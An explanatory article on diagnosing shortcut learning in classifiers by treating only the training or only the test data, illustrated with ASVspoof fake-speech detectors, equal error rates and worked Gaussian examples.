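# Treating only the training data or only the test data: a test of classifier robustness

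## Why one test score cannot show what a classifier has learned

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs or voice recordings into human and synthetic. Most current classifiers learn their sorting rule from labelled examples, so even their developers may not know what the rule is. One way to investigate it is to apply a known change, such as adding noise, compressing the sound files or trimming silence, to all of the training data or all of the test data, but not both. Comparing the resulting error with the error when the training and test data match gives evidence about how robust the classifier is and which cues it depends on.

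Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set. They train the classifier on the first and measure its error on the second. This guards against memorisation, since a program that merely stored its training examples would do perfectly on those and badly on the rest. It also assumes that both sets come from the same probability distribution, P_train(x, y) = P_test(x, y), where x is an input and y its label. A random split makes this true, but the assumption may not hold when people use the classifier on data from elsewhere.

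Even where the assumption holds, a classifier can get a good score by using any of several rules. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on a test set with the same layout, so you can't tell from the test score which one the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and category, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training data indicated that shape was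 the intended rule.

### Two reasons for failure on new data

If a classifier does well on its own test set but badly elsewhere, the new inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies coughs. Once its developers offer it as a phone app, users record coughs with their own phones' microphones, so the recordings differ from those in the training data, even though the same kind of cough still has the same label.

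Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira with introducing the idea in 2000. In theory the best possible classifier is the same before and after the shift, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out. In practice a model is fitted to its training inputs, and that fit may make it less accurate in regions where it had few or no examples. Almost any model performs worse after such a shift, and *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the drop does not mean the model learned the wrong features.

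The other possibility is that the model did learn the wrong features. An artefact is a property of the data that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was made. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make decisions, but a particular model may ignore it.

Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, deliberately created an artefact to watch this happen. Some speech generators embed an inaudible watermark in everything they produce so that others can trace a recording's source. Müller and Debus trained two copies of the same fake-speech detector on the same recordings. For one copy, they added a watermark to every fake in the training set but not to the genuine speech. The other copy, the control, was trained without watermarks. They then tested both copies on fakes without a watermark. The copy trained on watermarked fakes classified 80% of these as genuine,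 against 37% for the control. When the researchers added the watermark to genuine recordings instead, the first copy classified 58% of them as fake, against 0.3% for the control.

The control makes the experiment persuasive. If the watermark had caused errors only by making recordings sound odd, both copies should have rejected watermarked human speech, but only the copy whose training data linked the watermark to fake speech did so. The same thing can happen unintentionally. Müller and Debus sent 100 genuine English clips to a commercial detector, which wrongly flagged 4% of them without the watermark and 13% with it. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a good deal of synthetic speech from generators that apply this watermark by default.

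Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to read, count and do sums. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse tapped out the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present did, because the horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head.

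The vocabulary in this field is not quite settled. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "covariate mismatch" when the inputs of either class are distributed differently in training and testing, so that P(x | y) changes for some label y. The term covers both a new microphone and a vanished watermark, so it does not separate the two failures, which call for different remedies. More varied recordings may help a model that performs poorly on unfamiliar microphones, but a larger dataset with the same artefact leaves the shortcut in place.

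### The equal error rate

Research on fake speech mostly reports one figure, the equal error rate (EER). A detector gives each recording a score, higher for recordings that seem more genuine, and recordings that score above a threshold chosen by the operator pass. A miss is a genuine recording that fails, and a false alarm is a fake that passes. (Some papers swap the two names, but this doesn't change the EER.) Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate.

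Suppose a detector gives five genuine recordings the scores 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, and five fakes the scores 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Threshold | Genuine recordings that fail | Fakes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 5.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 7.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The two rates meet at a threshold of 5.5, so the EER is 20%. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and one that assigns scores at random has an EER of about 50%.

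An EER above 50% arises when the scores rank the classes the wrong way round. Subtracting every score in the example from 11 gives the genuine recordings 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the fakes 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. At a threshold of 5.5, four of the five genuine recordings now fail and four of the five fakes pass, so the EER is 80%. The detector still separates the classes as well as before, and reversing its verdicts would return the EER to 20%. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, call this a label flip.

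The detector that Müller and Debus trained on watermarked fakes had an EER of 0.7% when the test fakes carried the watermark, which would have looked excellent on its own. The EER rose to 31.2% when no recording carried the watermark, and to 74.6% when only the genuine recordings did. Unfamiliar input alone would normally push a detector towards guessing, which gives an EER of 50%. An EER well above 50% usually requires a cue that the detector learned to associate with one class to appear in the other.

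The EER uses a new threshold for each test, so it can hide a change that shifts the scores of both classes in the same direction. When Müller and Debus put the watermark on both genuine and fake test recordings, the EER was a fairly mild 17.4%, but at its fixed threshold the detector rejected 58% of the genuine ones.

### Detecting fake speech: the ASVspoof 2019 data

Researchers have developed the one-sided experiment furthest in the detection of spoofed speech, which is synthesised or converted to sound like a particular person. Genuine human recordings are usually called bona fide speech. The problem of detecting spoofed speech arose from automatic speaker verification, which a bank, for instance, may use to check a caller's identity by voice. A series of public competitions called ASVspoof supplies researchers with common data, and the most relevant dataset here is the logical access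 (LA) part of the 2019 edition. In logical access, the user is remote, such as a telephone banking customer, and fake speech enters the system directly as a digital signal, without passing through a loudspeaker or a room.

Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) built the ASVspoof 2019 dataset from studio-quality English recordings of 107 people. They divided the speakers into three groups so that no voice appears in more than one part of the data. Developers fit a detector on the training part, use the development part to choose between versions of it, and report its error on the evaluation part.

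| Part | Speakers | Bona fide recordings | Spoofed recordings | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 (A01–A06) |
| Development | 20 | 2,548 | 22,296 | 6 (A01–A06) |
| Evaluation | 67 | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13 (A07–A19) |

An attack type is one particular algorithm for producing fake speech. The six in training are four text-to-speech systems, which turn written text into speech, and two voice conversion systems, which make one person's speech sound like another's. The thirteen in evaluation are seven text-to-speech systems and six voice conversion systems. Elabid and Arar (2026) note in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* that only two of the thirteen, A16 and A19, reuse algorithms from the training part. In the evaluation part, fakes outnumber genuine recordings by almost nine to one, so a program that called everything fake would be right about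 90% of the time. This imbalance does not affect the EER, because its error rates are calculated separately for fake and genuine recordings.

The eleven new algorithms in the evaluation part make the dataset a harder test than a random split would be, but they do not remove an artefact that runs through all of its parts. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that the bona fide recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the spoofed ones. Engineers usually trim silence from the recordings on which they train a text-to-speech system, so the system produces speech with little silence around it. A new synthesis algorithm trained on recordings trimmed in the same way produces the same artefact, and detectors do exploit it.

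The experiments repeatedly use two detectors. The older one summarises the spectrum of each short slice of sound in a few numbers, called linear frequency cepstral coefficients. It fits a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to each class and scores a recording by which of the two models fits it better. The newer one, AASIST, is a neural network that takes in about four seconds of raw waveform and combines patterns across frequency and time, using learned weights for how much each part of the signal should influence the rest. Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021) reported in *AASIST* an average EER of 1.13% on the evaluation part over three training runs. The design is still used, now often on top of a large pretrained speech model, as in *SpAArSIST* (2026).

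AASIST's EER near 1%, measured mostly on attacks it was not trained on, does not show that it recognises synthetic speech in general. It could get a similar score by relying partly on silences in the recordings.

Testing on a second dataset helps only partly, because the two datasets may differ in more than one way. *Spooftral* (2026) describes how the 2021 edition of ASVspoof sent speech through telephone codecs, the compression schemes of phone and internet calls, while participants still had to train on the 2019 data. Müller and colleagues tested another neural network, RawNet2, on both editions, and its EER rose from 3.61% on the 2019 evaluation data to 10.38% on the 2021 telephone speech. One likely cause is that the network had never encountered codecs. Rubio and colleagues also found that silences separate the classes less well in the 2021 data than in the 2019 data, so a weakened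 shortcut could account for some of the rise. The two error rates alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

A treatment is a known change that an experimenter applies to the inputs without changing the labels. The experimenter therefore knows what changed, but not why the change raises the error. For example, trimming the silence from every test recording removes a cue from a detector that relied on silence. But the trimmed recordings also begin and end more abruptly than anything in the training set, which might cause errors even in a detector that never relied on silence. The rise in error alone does not show whether the classifier lost a shortcut or the inputs became unfamiliar.

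## Choosing which parts of the data to treat

An experimenter can treat any combination of four blocks of data, since the spoofed and bona fide classes each have a training part and a test part. Sahidullah and colleagues write each combination as four binary digits, in the order training spoofed, training bona fide, test spoofed, test bona fide. A 1 marks a treated block and a 0 an untreated one. For example, trimming all of the test recordings and none of the training recordings is 0011.

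When both classes get the same treatment, only the conditions of the training and test data vary. E(a,b) is the error of a model trained in condition a and tested in condition b, where O means original data and T means treated data. Treating only the test data gives E(O,T), and treating only the training data gives E(T,O). In the matched cases, E(O,O) and E(T,T), the training and test data are in the same condition.

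Four digits allow sixteen codes, and Sahidullah and colleagues give names to ten of them.

| Code | Treated recordings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | None | E(O,O), the baseline |
| 1111 | All | E(T,T), how well a model can do the task on treated data |
| 1100 | All training recordings | E(T,O), a change of domain made on the training side |
| 0011 | All test recordings | E(O,T), how a model trained on original data copes with treated input |
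| 0101 | Bona fide, in training and test | Plant a cue and keep it in place, to see whether the error falls |
| 1010 | Spoofed, in training and test | The same, with the cue on the spoofed class |
| 0110 | Bona fide in training, spoofed in the test | Plant a cue and then switch it, to see whether the model follows it to the wrong answer |
| 1001 | Spoofed in training, bona fide in the test | The same, with the classes exchanged |
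| 0010 | Spoofed, in the test only | How the treatment moves the scores of fakes |
| 0001 | Bona fide, in the test only | How the treatment moves the scores of genuine speech |

An earlier version of the design, by Shim and colleagues, had only 0000 and the four codes that treat one class in training and one in the test. It could not simulate a plain change of domain, because no condition treated both classes in the training data or both in the test data. The 2026 version added the other five codes.

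The watermark experiment by Müller and Debus fits the same scheme. The codes for the detector trained on watermarked fakes all begin with 10. Müller and Debus tested it under 1010 and 1001, and also under 1000, with none of the test recordings watermarked, and 1011, with all of them watermarked. The table does not include 1000 or 1011.

### Applying the treatment

A treatment is a function f that turns a recording x into another recording x′ = f(x; z). The control parameter z sets the strength of the treatment, and the experimenter draws a value of z for each recording from a chosen distribution P(z). For white noise, for example, z is the signal-to-noise ratio, which Shim and colleagues drew at random from between 0 and 30 decibels. At 0 decibels the noise has as much power as the speech, and at 30 it has a thousandth as much. Some treatments, such as µ-law coding, have no parameter. This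 scheme from digital telephony rounds each sample of the waveform to one of 255 levels, in the same way for every recording.

When strengths are random, the result is an average over mild and severe cases. To find the noise level at which a detector fails, an experimenter has to fix z and repeat the test at several values.

Each block also has a treatment probability ρ. In a block of M recordings, the experimenter treats ρM recordings chosen at random, rounding ρM down to a whole number. With ρ = 0.25, for example, the experimenter would treat 1,838 of the 7,355 bona fide evaluation recordings. In the ten codes of the table, every ρ is either 0 or 1. Sahidullah and colleagues also tried values in between, but only on the test side. This saved computation because each new mixture of training data requires training a new model, while one trained model can score any number of altered test sets.

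Everything else has to stay the same, or a change in the error could have some other cause. The treatment keeps the labels and replaces recordings one for one, so the size of the dataset and the proportions of the classes do not change. For each detector, Sahidullah and colleagues also kept the same architecture, loss function, optimiser, number of training epochs, batch size, rule for choosing between versions of the model, and recipe for data augmentation. The same person ran all the experiments on a given detector, in the same computing environment. Elabid and Arar noticed that their own computing environment was changing the version of a key software library between sessions, though the two versions they compared gave identical results.

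In Shim and colleagues' design, the development data always get the same treatment as the training data. If they got the test data's treatment instead, the experimenter would end up choosing the version of the model that copes best with that treatment, and the test condition would no longer be entirely new.

Data augmentation, which randomly alters training recordings to make a model more robust, can also make the untreated training data resemble the treated data. If the augmentation adds noise, some of the "original" training data are already noisy. Noise in the test data will then probably reduce the model's performance less than it would if the model had been trained without augmentation.

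### Treating both classes alike

A treatment plants a new artefact if knowing that a recording received it helps to predict the label. Let π be the share of bona fide recordings in the training data, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the treatment probabilities of the bona fide and spoofed training recordings. By Bayes' rule,

P(bona fide | treated) = πρ₁ / (πρ₁ + (1 − π)ρ₀).

If ρ₁ = ρ₀, the two probabilities cancel and the result is π, the same as for a recording picked at random. In the training part of ASVspoof 2019, π is about 10%. If an experimenter adds noise to half of each class, about 10% of the noisy recordings are bona fide, so the noise provides no information about the class. If the experimenter adds noise to half of the bona fide recordings but only a tenth of the spoofed ones, 36% of the noisy recordings are bona fide, and a model could use the noise to help predict the class.

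Train-only and test-only treatment are extreme cases of equal probabilities, with ρ₁ = ρ₀ = 1 in one split and ρ₁ = ρ₀ = 0 in the other. A model learns only from the training split, where either every recording is treated or none is, so it can't learn to predict the label from whether a recording was treated.

A more general argument also covers the strength of the treatment and any traces it leaves in the sound. If the experimenter never consults the label, the treated recording x′ depends only on the original recording x and a random number z. It therefore can't contain any information about the label y that x did not already contain. In symbols,

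I(y; x′) ≤ I(y; x),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It does not hold for class-dependent treatment, which gives a treatment to one class only, because the experimenter then uses the label to decide which recordings to change.

The inequality limits how much information the recordings contain about the label, but treating both classes alike can still change which cues carry that information and how easily a model can use them. For instance, trimming the ASVspoof 2019 recordings adds no artefact, but it weakens or removes the existing difference in silence between the classes.

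Noise can have a similar effect. Sahidullah and colleagues built a simple classifier whose only input was an estimate of each recording's signal-to-noise ratio. It separated the two classes of the original data with an EER of 34%, so the classes already differ in their noise levels. Adding strong noise to every recording would hide much of this difference.

A treatment can also turn a difference that the detector cannot use into one that it can. Suppose the bona fide recordings in a dataset are quieter than the fakes, and the detector begins by adjusting every recording to the same volume. That adjustment removes the difference in loudness. But if the experimenter first adds noise of a fixed power, the quieter recordings end up with more noise relative to their speech, and adjusting the volume does not change that ratio. Setting the noise level relative to each recording, as Shim and colleagues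 did, avoids the problem.

Exceptions to the treatment can favour one class too. Elabid and Arar left a recording untrimmed if trimming would have reduced it to less than half a second. One of their test sets, In-the-Wild, contains genuine and fake recordings of public figures. At their strictest trimming threshold, the exception applied to 4.70% of its genuine recordings and 1.76% of its fakes, so silence remained more often in genuine speech even though the rule did not refer to the label. The percentages are small, but an experimenter should count such cases separately for each class.

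Sahidullah and colleagues call 1100 and 0011 "domain mismatched" and count them as fair evaluations. The term fits best when the treatment affects no artefact in the data, so it fits trimming less well.

### Treating one class only

A class-dependent treatment deliberately creates an artefact. Under 0101, for example, every bona fide training recording has the treatment and no spoofed one does, so a model can classify every training example correctly by detecting the treatment. The treatment stays on the same class in the test data, so Shim and colleagues expected the error to fall below the baseline. Under 0110, the treatment moves to the spoofed recordings in the test data, so a model that relies on it should make more errors than the baseline. With MP3 compression, the GMM detector had an EER of 0% when the treatment stayed on the same class and about 98% or more when it switched.

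Those figures describe models that the experimenters trained on doctored data. They show that this kind of detector will learn to use MP3 compression as a cue if the cue is planted in the training data. They do not show that a detector trained on the original recordings uses compression, because those recordings lacked the planted cue. To find out what an existing model relies on, the experimenter has to leave its training data alone and change the test data.

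High susceptibility to a cue is a reason to check a dataset for that cue. Suppose a company collected its genuine speech from compressed podcasts and generated its fakes as uncompressed files. The experiment suggests that a GMM detector trained on this data would probably learn to detect compression. The company would still need to test its own detector to find out.

A planted cue also usually predicts the label more reliably than a natural one. In 0101 and 1010 the treatment predicts it perfectly, whereas natural artefacts tend to overlap between the classes. For example, some bona fide recordings have short silences and some fakes have long ones. A model may rely heavily on a perfect cue and much less on an imperfect one, so planting a perfect cue can exaggerate the danger. An experimenter could plant weaker cues by treating the two training classes with different probabilities between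 0 and 1, but Sahidullah and colleagues used only 0 and 1 for the training data.

The codes 0010 and 0001 also treat one class, but only in the test data, so an experimenter can use them to test an existing model and see how the treatment affects each class separately. Suppose that noise lowers the detector's scores for both classes by the same amount, making every recording look more like a fake. Treating only the bona fide recordings then raises the EER, because their scores move towards those of the fakes, and treating only the fakes lowers it, because their scores move further away. Treating both (0011) leaves the EER unchanged, so an experimenter who ran only that test would miss the shift.

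### Matched and mismatched conditions in speech recognition

Researchers in speech recognition have long compared matched with mismatched data, because background noise makes programs trained on clean speech much less accurate. Renals, in *Environmental robustness*, defines the matched condition as training in the same noise as the test, which is rarely possible because engineers seldom know the test conditions fully in advance. The usual substitute is multi-style training, on speech in various noise conditions. In the 1980s the styles were ways of speaking, such as fast, loud or clear. The later Aurora-2 benchmark made the comparison systematic, using strings of spoken English digits with added noise. Its catalogue entry, ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0*, lists a clean training set, a test set with noises that do not match the training noises, and a test for convolutional distortion,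 which a different microphone or telephone line can cause. Droppo and Acero, in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, trained a recogniser on the benchmark's noisy training data and then added a processing step tuned to the same data. In their best results, this step cut the word error rate from 7.16% to 6.37% on noise types that occurred in training, but only from 7.38% to 7.21% on new ones. Such experiments measured how well a recogniser coped with noise in order to improve it. The shortcut experiments use the same comparison to find out which cues a classifier depends on.

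### Working with a small budget

Training usually takes the most computation. The ten codes in the table need only four trained models, one for each way of treating the training data, and the model trained on original data can be reused for every treatment. Testing five treatments on one detector takes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 training runs, not counting repeats to measure random variation. If the experimenter drops the codes that treat a single class in training, six runs are enough.

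Someone who can't retrain the model, such as a customer with a finished commercial detector, can still run 0000 and 0011. The scores from these two runs also give the results for 0010 and 0001, because the customer can combine the treated recordings of one class with the original recordings of the other. Training one more model, on treated data, gives both E(T,T) and E(T,O).

Saving the trained models avoids having to retrain them for the mismatched cells. Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a large pretrained speech network. They used 240 training runs for the matched cells and another 240 for the two mismatched ones. The new models scored exactly the same as the old ones on the matched tests, so saved copies would have been enough. When they repeated the experiment with stricter trimming, they computed the mismatched cells for only three layers.

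The experimenter needs E(O,O) as a baseline to measure how much the treatment reduces accuracy. E(O,T) is the only test of the original model on treated input. It is needed because E(O,O) and E(T,T) can both be low even if the original model relied on an artefact, since a model trained on treated data may find other cues that work as well. E(T,T) is needed to tell whether the treated recordings are hard for any model of this kind or only for one that did not train on them.

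E(T,O) is the least damaging cell to omit. It shows how well a model trained on treated data handles ordinary recordings, and whether a change of condition hurts that model as much as it hurts the original one. Elabid and Arar compared their work with four earlier studies of silence. One covered all four cells, two covered three, and one covered two. One of the studies with three cells tested ten detectors but left out E(T,O), although measuring it takes only one more round of scoring for any detector already trained on trimmed speech.

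## What each train and test combination can show

Once an experimenter has measured all four cells, subtracting one from another shows how each change affected the error. Elabid and Arar define six such differences, in percentage points of EER, of which these four are the most useful.

| Effect | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Test-only | E(O,T) − E(O,O) | The cost of treating the test data, for a model trained on original data |
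| Train-only | E(T,O) − E(O,O) | The cost of treating the training data, when the test data are original |
| Total | E(T,T) − E(O,O) | The cost of treating both |
| Interaction | [E(T,T) − E(T,O)] − [E(O,T) − E(O,O)] | How far the cost of treating the test data depends on the training data |

Suppose E(O,O) is 2%, E(O,T) is 12%, E(T,O) is 6% and E(T,T) is 7%. Treating only the test data adds 10 points to the error, treating only the training data adds 4, and treating both adds 5. Treating the test data adds 1 point (from 6% to 7%) for the model trained on treated data, compared with 10 for the model trained on original data, so the interaction is 1 − 10 = −9 points.

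Removing the brackets from the definition gives the interaction a simpler form:

I = E(T,T) − E(T,O) − E(O,T) + E(O,O)
= [E(O,O) + E(T,T)] − [E(O,T) + E(T,O)].

The interaction is the sum of the matched cells minus the sum of the mismatched cells. In the example, it is (2 + 7) − (12 + 6) = −9. It also equals the total effect minus the two one-sided effects, 5 − 10 − 4, so it is zero when the one-sided effects add up to the total.

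Grouping the same four terms by test condition shows why the interaction is usually negative:

I = [E(O,O) − E(T,O)] + [E(T,T) − E(O,T)].

Each bracket compares two models on the same test data. The model with matching training data usually makes fewer errors, which makes both brackets negative. So a negative interaction may mean only that models do best on the kind of data they trained on, which is true with or without a shortcut.

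The interaction is sometimes zero or positive. It is zero if noise makes a cue harder to measure but does not change the best way to use it, because the two models then follow the same rule. It can be positive because mismatched training data are sometimes more useful than the same amount of matched data. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) gives the example of learning from controlled laboratory data for a task with noisy real-world data. Elabid and Arar tested 24 configurations on In-the-Wild and found one positive interaction whose confidence interval excluded zero, though only barely.

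### The recovered part and the lasting part

The test-only effect combines two losses, which E(T,T) separates:

E(O,T) − E(O,O) = [E(O,T) − E(T,T)] + [E(T,T) − E(O,O)].

The first bracket is the recovered part, the loss that disappears when the model is retrained on treated data. The second is the lasting part, which remains after retraining and equals the total effect. In the example above, each is 5 points. Elabid and Arar report the recovered part with its sign reversed, as the effect of trimming the training audio when the test audio is already trimmed. They call it Δ_train, which is easy to confuse with the train-only effect.

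The recovered part is useful because it compares two models on the same test data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets in which the training and test data come from different places, times or people, illustrates this with photographs of wheat. The task is to find the heads of the wheat plants, which is harder where wheat grows densely. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America. If the North American fields were denser, a model trained in Europe would do worse on the North American photographs than on the European ones, but so might a model trained in North America. Comparing the European model's scores on the two continents would therefore exaggerate the effect of the change of continent.

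*WILDS* recommends training a second model on data like the test data and comparing both models on the test set. It rarely had enough labelled data for this, so for several datasets the second model was trained on a mixture that included some such data. On the wheat photographs, this model reached 63.3% accuracy, against 49.6% for the model trained without North American data. A one-sided experiment avoids this shortage because the experimenter can treat every training example and keep its label.

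*Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) uses an artificial example to show that a rise in error can be misleading. In one domain, a simple rule predicts every label correctly. In the other, 60% of the examples have random labels, and the rule gets 30% of all labels wrong. The error rises by 30 points, but no other rule would do better in the second domain, so all of this loss would be lasting. The paper therefore recommends comparing excess risk, which is a model's error minus the lowest error achievable in the same domain. If the retrained model comes close to that minimum, the recovered part of the loss is approximately the original model's excess risk on treated data.

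Most of the lost accuracy can be recovered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that estimate which pixels an image classifier relies on. Researchers often check such methods by deleting the chosen pixels and measuring the fall in accuracy. As a control, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

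| Training photographs | Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.68% |
| Original | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

The network lost 76.2 points in the test-only condition. Retraining recovered 63.0 of them, and the other 13.2 remained lost. Without the retrained network, the photographs would have seemed to no longer contain any usable information.

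E(T,T) is a rough gauge of how much information about the label remains in the treated data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cites earlier findings that more mutual information between inputs and labels generally allows higher accuracy after retraining. But the lasting part can also include failures of the model or of its training. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) compared programs that compute medical images from X-ray measurements. The ranking collapsed when programs trained on clean data received noisy measurements, and it largely returned after retraining on noisy data. Two programs still failed completely, because their design forced a close fit to a noise-free model of the scanner. A third scored 0.61 after retraining, against 0.70 on clean data, which the paper attributes to keeping the settings that had been best for clean data. An experimenter who tunes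 a model on original data should also tune the retrained model on treated data, or the lasting part will be too large.

The lasting part can also be negative, because a real model can do better on treated data than on the originals. The best possible classifier couldn't, since treatment adds no information about the label. Elabid and Arar found that trimming both the training and test recordings reduced the error on In-the-Wild for most of WavLM's layers. They trained their classifiers only on ASVspoof recordings, so there was no reason to expect the classifiers to be optimal for In-the-Wild, with or without trimming.

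A large recovered part does not guarantee general robustness. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted images. The networks recognised objects better than people did under the distortion used in training, but did very poorly under other distortions.

### An example with two features

The following example uses invented numbers. In its three versions, different causes produce the same test-only error.

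Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features, x₁ and x₂. Given the label, the features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. Only their means can depend on the label. The classifier computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts +1 if the score is above zero. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the score also has a variance of 1 on original data.

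If the mean of the score is m for inputs labelled +1, it is −m for those labelled −1. An error occurs when random variation pushes the score across zero. The probability of an error is Φ(−m/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the score and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This error probability is the same for both labels, so it is also the EER. The main calculations use Φ(−1) = 15.87%, Φ(−2) = 2.28% and Φ(−2.73) = 0.31%.

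### A removed cue

In this version, x₁ is the signal the classifier is supposed to use, with mean y, and x₂ is an artefact with mean √3·y, or about 1.73y. The best weights are proportional to the means, which gives 0.5 for the signal and 0.866 for the artefact. The treatment sets the artefact to zero in every input.

- E(O,O): the mean score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.866 × 1.73 = 2, so the error is Φ(−2) = 2.28%.
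- E(O,T): only 0.5x₁ remains of the score. Its mean and its standard deviation are both 0.5, so the error is Φ(−0.5/0.5) = Φ(−1) = 15.87%.
- E(T,O): the retrained model has learned to use the signal alone. It ignores the artefact even though the original test data contain it, so its mean score is 1 and its error is 15.87%.
- E(T,T): the retrained model again uses the signal alone, with an error of 15.87%.

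Setting the artefact to some other constant would move all scores by the same amount, which would not change the EER.

The value of E(T,O) depends on the assumption that the artefact gets a weight of zero. The artefact never varies in training, so it could have any weight without affecting the training error, but a training method that penalises unnecessary weights would give it a weight of zero. If the artefact instead got √3 times the signal's weight, E(T,O) would be 2.28%. If it got −1/√3 times the signal's weight, it would cancel the signal in the original test data, and E(T,O) would be 50%.

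### Unfamiliar input

Now there is no artefact. The signal x₁ has mean 2y, and x₂ has mean zero for both labels, so it is irrelevant. The original model uses x₁ alone. The treatment rotates the pair of features by 60 degrees:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ − 0.866x₂
x₂′ = 0.866x₁ + 0.5x₂.

- E(O,O): the mean score is 2, so the error is 2.28%.
- E(O,T): the model still uses only the first feature, which is now x₁′. Its mean is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and its variance is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the error is 15.87%.
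- E(T,O): retraining gives weights of 0.5 and 0.866, which suit rotated data. On original data, the score is 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the error is 15.87%.
- E(T,T): on rotated data, the same weights give 0.5x₁′ + 0.866x₂′ = x₁. The retrained model has the whole signal back, and its error is 2.28%.

The treatment destroyed no information, since rotating the features back would restore every input exactly. The original model failed only because the rotation had moved the signal to different directions from the ones the model used.

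### Excess reliance on an artefact with a substitute

In the last version, the signal and the artefact are equally informative, each with mean 2y. The best classifier would give each a weight of 0.707. Suppose instead that training produced weights of 0.5 for the signal and 0.866 for the artefact. The treatment replaces the artefact with noise of mean zero and variance 1.

- E(O,O): the mean score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.866 × 2 = 2.73, so the error is 0.31%.
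- E(O,T): the artefact now contributes only noise. The mean score is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the variance is still 1, so the error is 15.87%.
- E(T,O): the retrained model uses the signal alone, which the original test data also contain. Its mean score is 2 and its error is 2.28%.
- E(T,T): the retrained model again uses the signal alone, with an error of 2.28%.

The uneven weights barely affect the error in an ordinary test. Equal weights would have reduced E(O,O) only from 0.31% to 0.23%, but they would have roughly halved E(O,T), from 15.87% to 7.86%. Even with equal weights, retraining would have recovered 5.6 points. A recovered part therefore doesn't by itself show that a model relied on the artefact more than it should have.

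Real networks overweight some cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well features predict the label and how available they are to the network. Deep networks deviated from the statistically optimal classifier and could favor a more available feature over a more predictive one.

Theory also gives a reason to expect this. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks with labels of ±1 and normally distributed clusters of data. When most training examples belonged to clusters with a shortcut feature, the network learned that feature faster and still gave it more influence at the end of training. The difference in final influence depended on how widely the examples varied within each cluster, and it vanished when they hardly varied. The competing cues in that analysis belong to different groups of examples,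 whereas every input in the example above has both. The analysis makes uneven weights plausible but doesn't predict their size.

### Comparing the three versions

| | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Recovered part | Lasting part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed cue | 2.28% | 15.87% | 15.87% | 15.87% | 0 | 13.6 | −13.6 |
| Unfamiliar input | 2.28% | 15.87% | 15.87% | 2.28% | 13.6 | 0 | −27.2 |
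| Excess reliance | 0.31% | 15.87% | 2.28% | 2.28% | 13.6 | 2.0 | −15.6 |

E(O,T) is the same in every row, so the test-only condition alone cannot distinguish a lost shortcut from unfamiliar input. The interaction is no better as a diagnosis, because it is negative in every row and largest for unfamiliar input, where there is no artefact.

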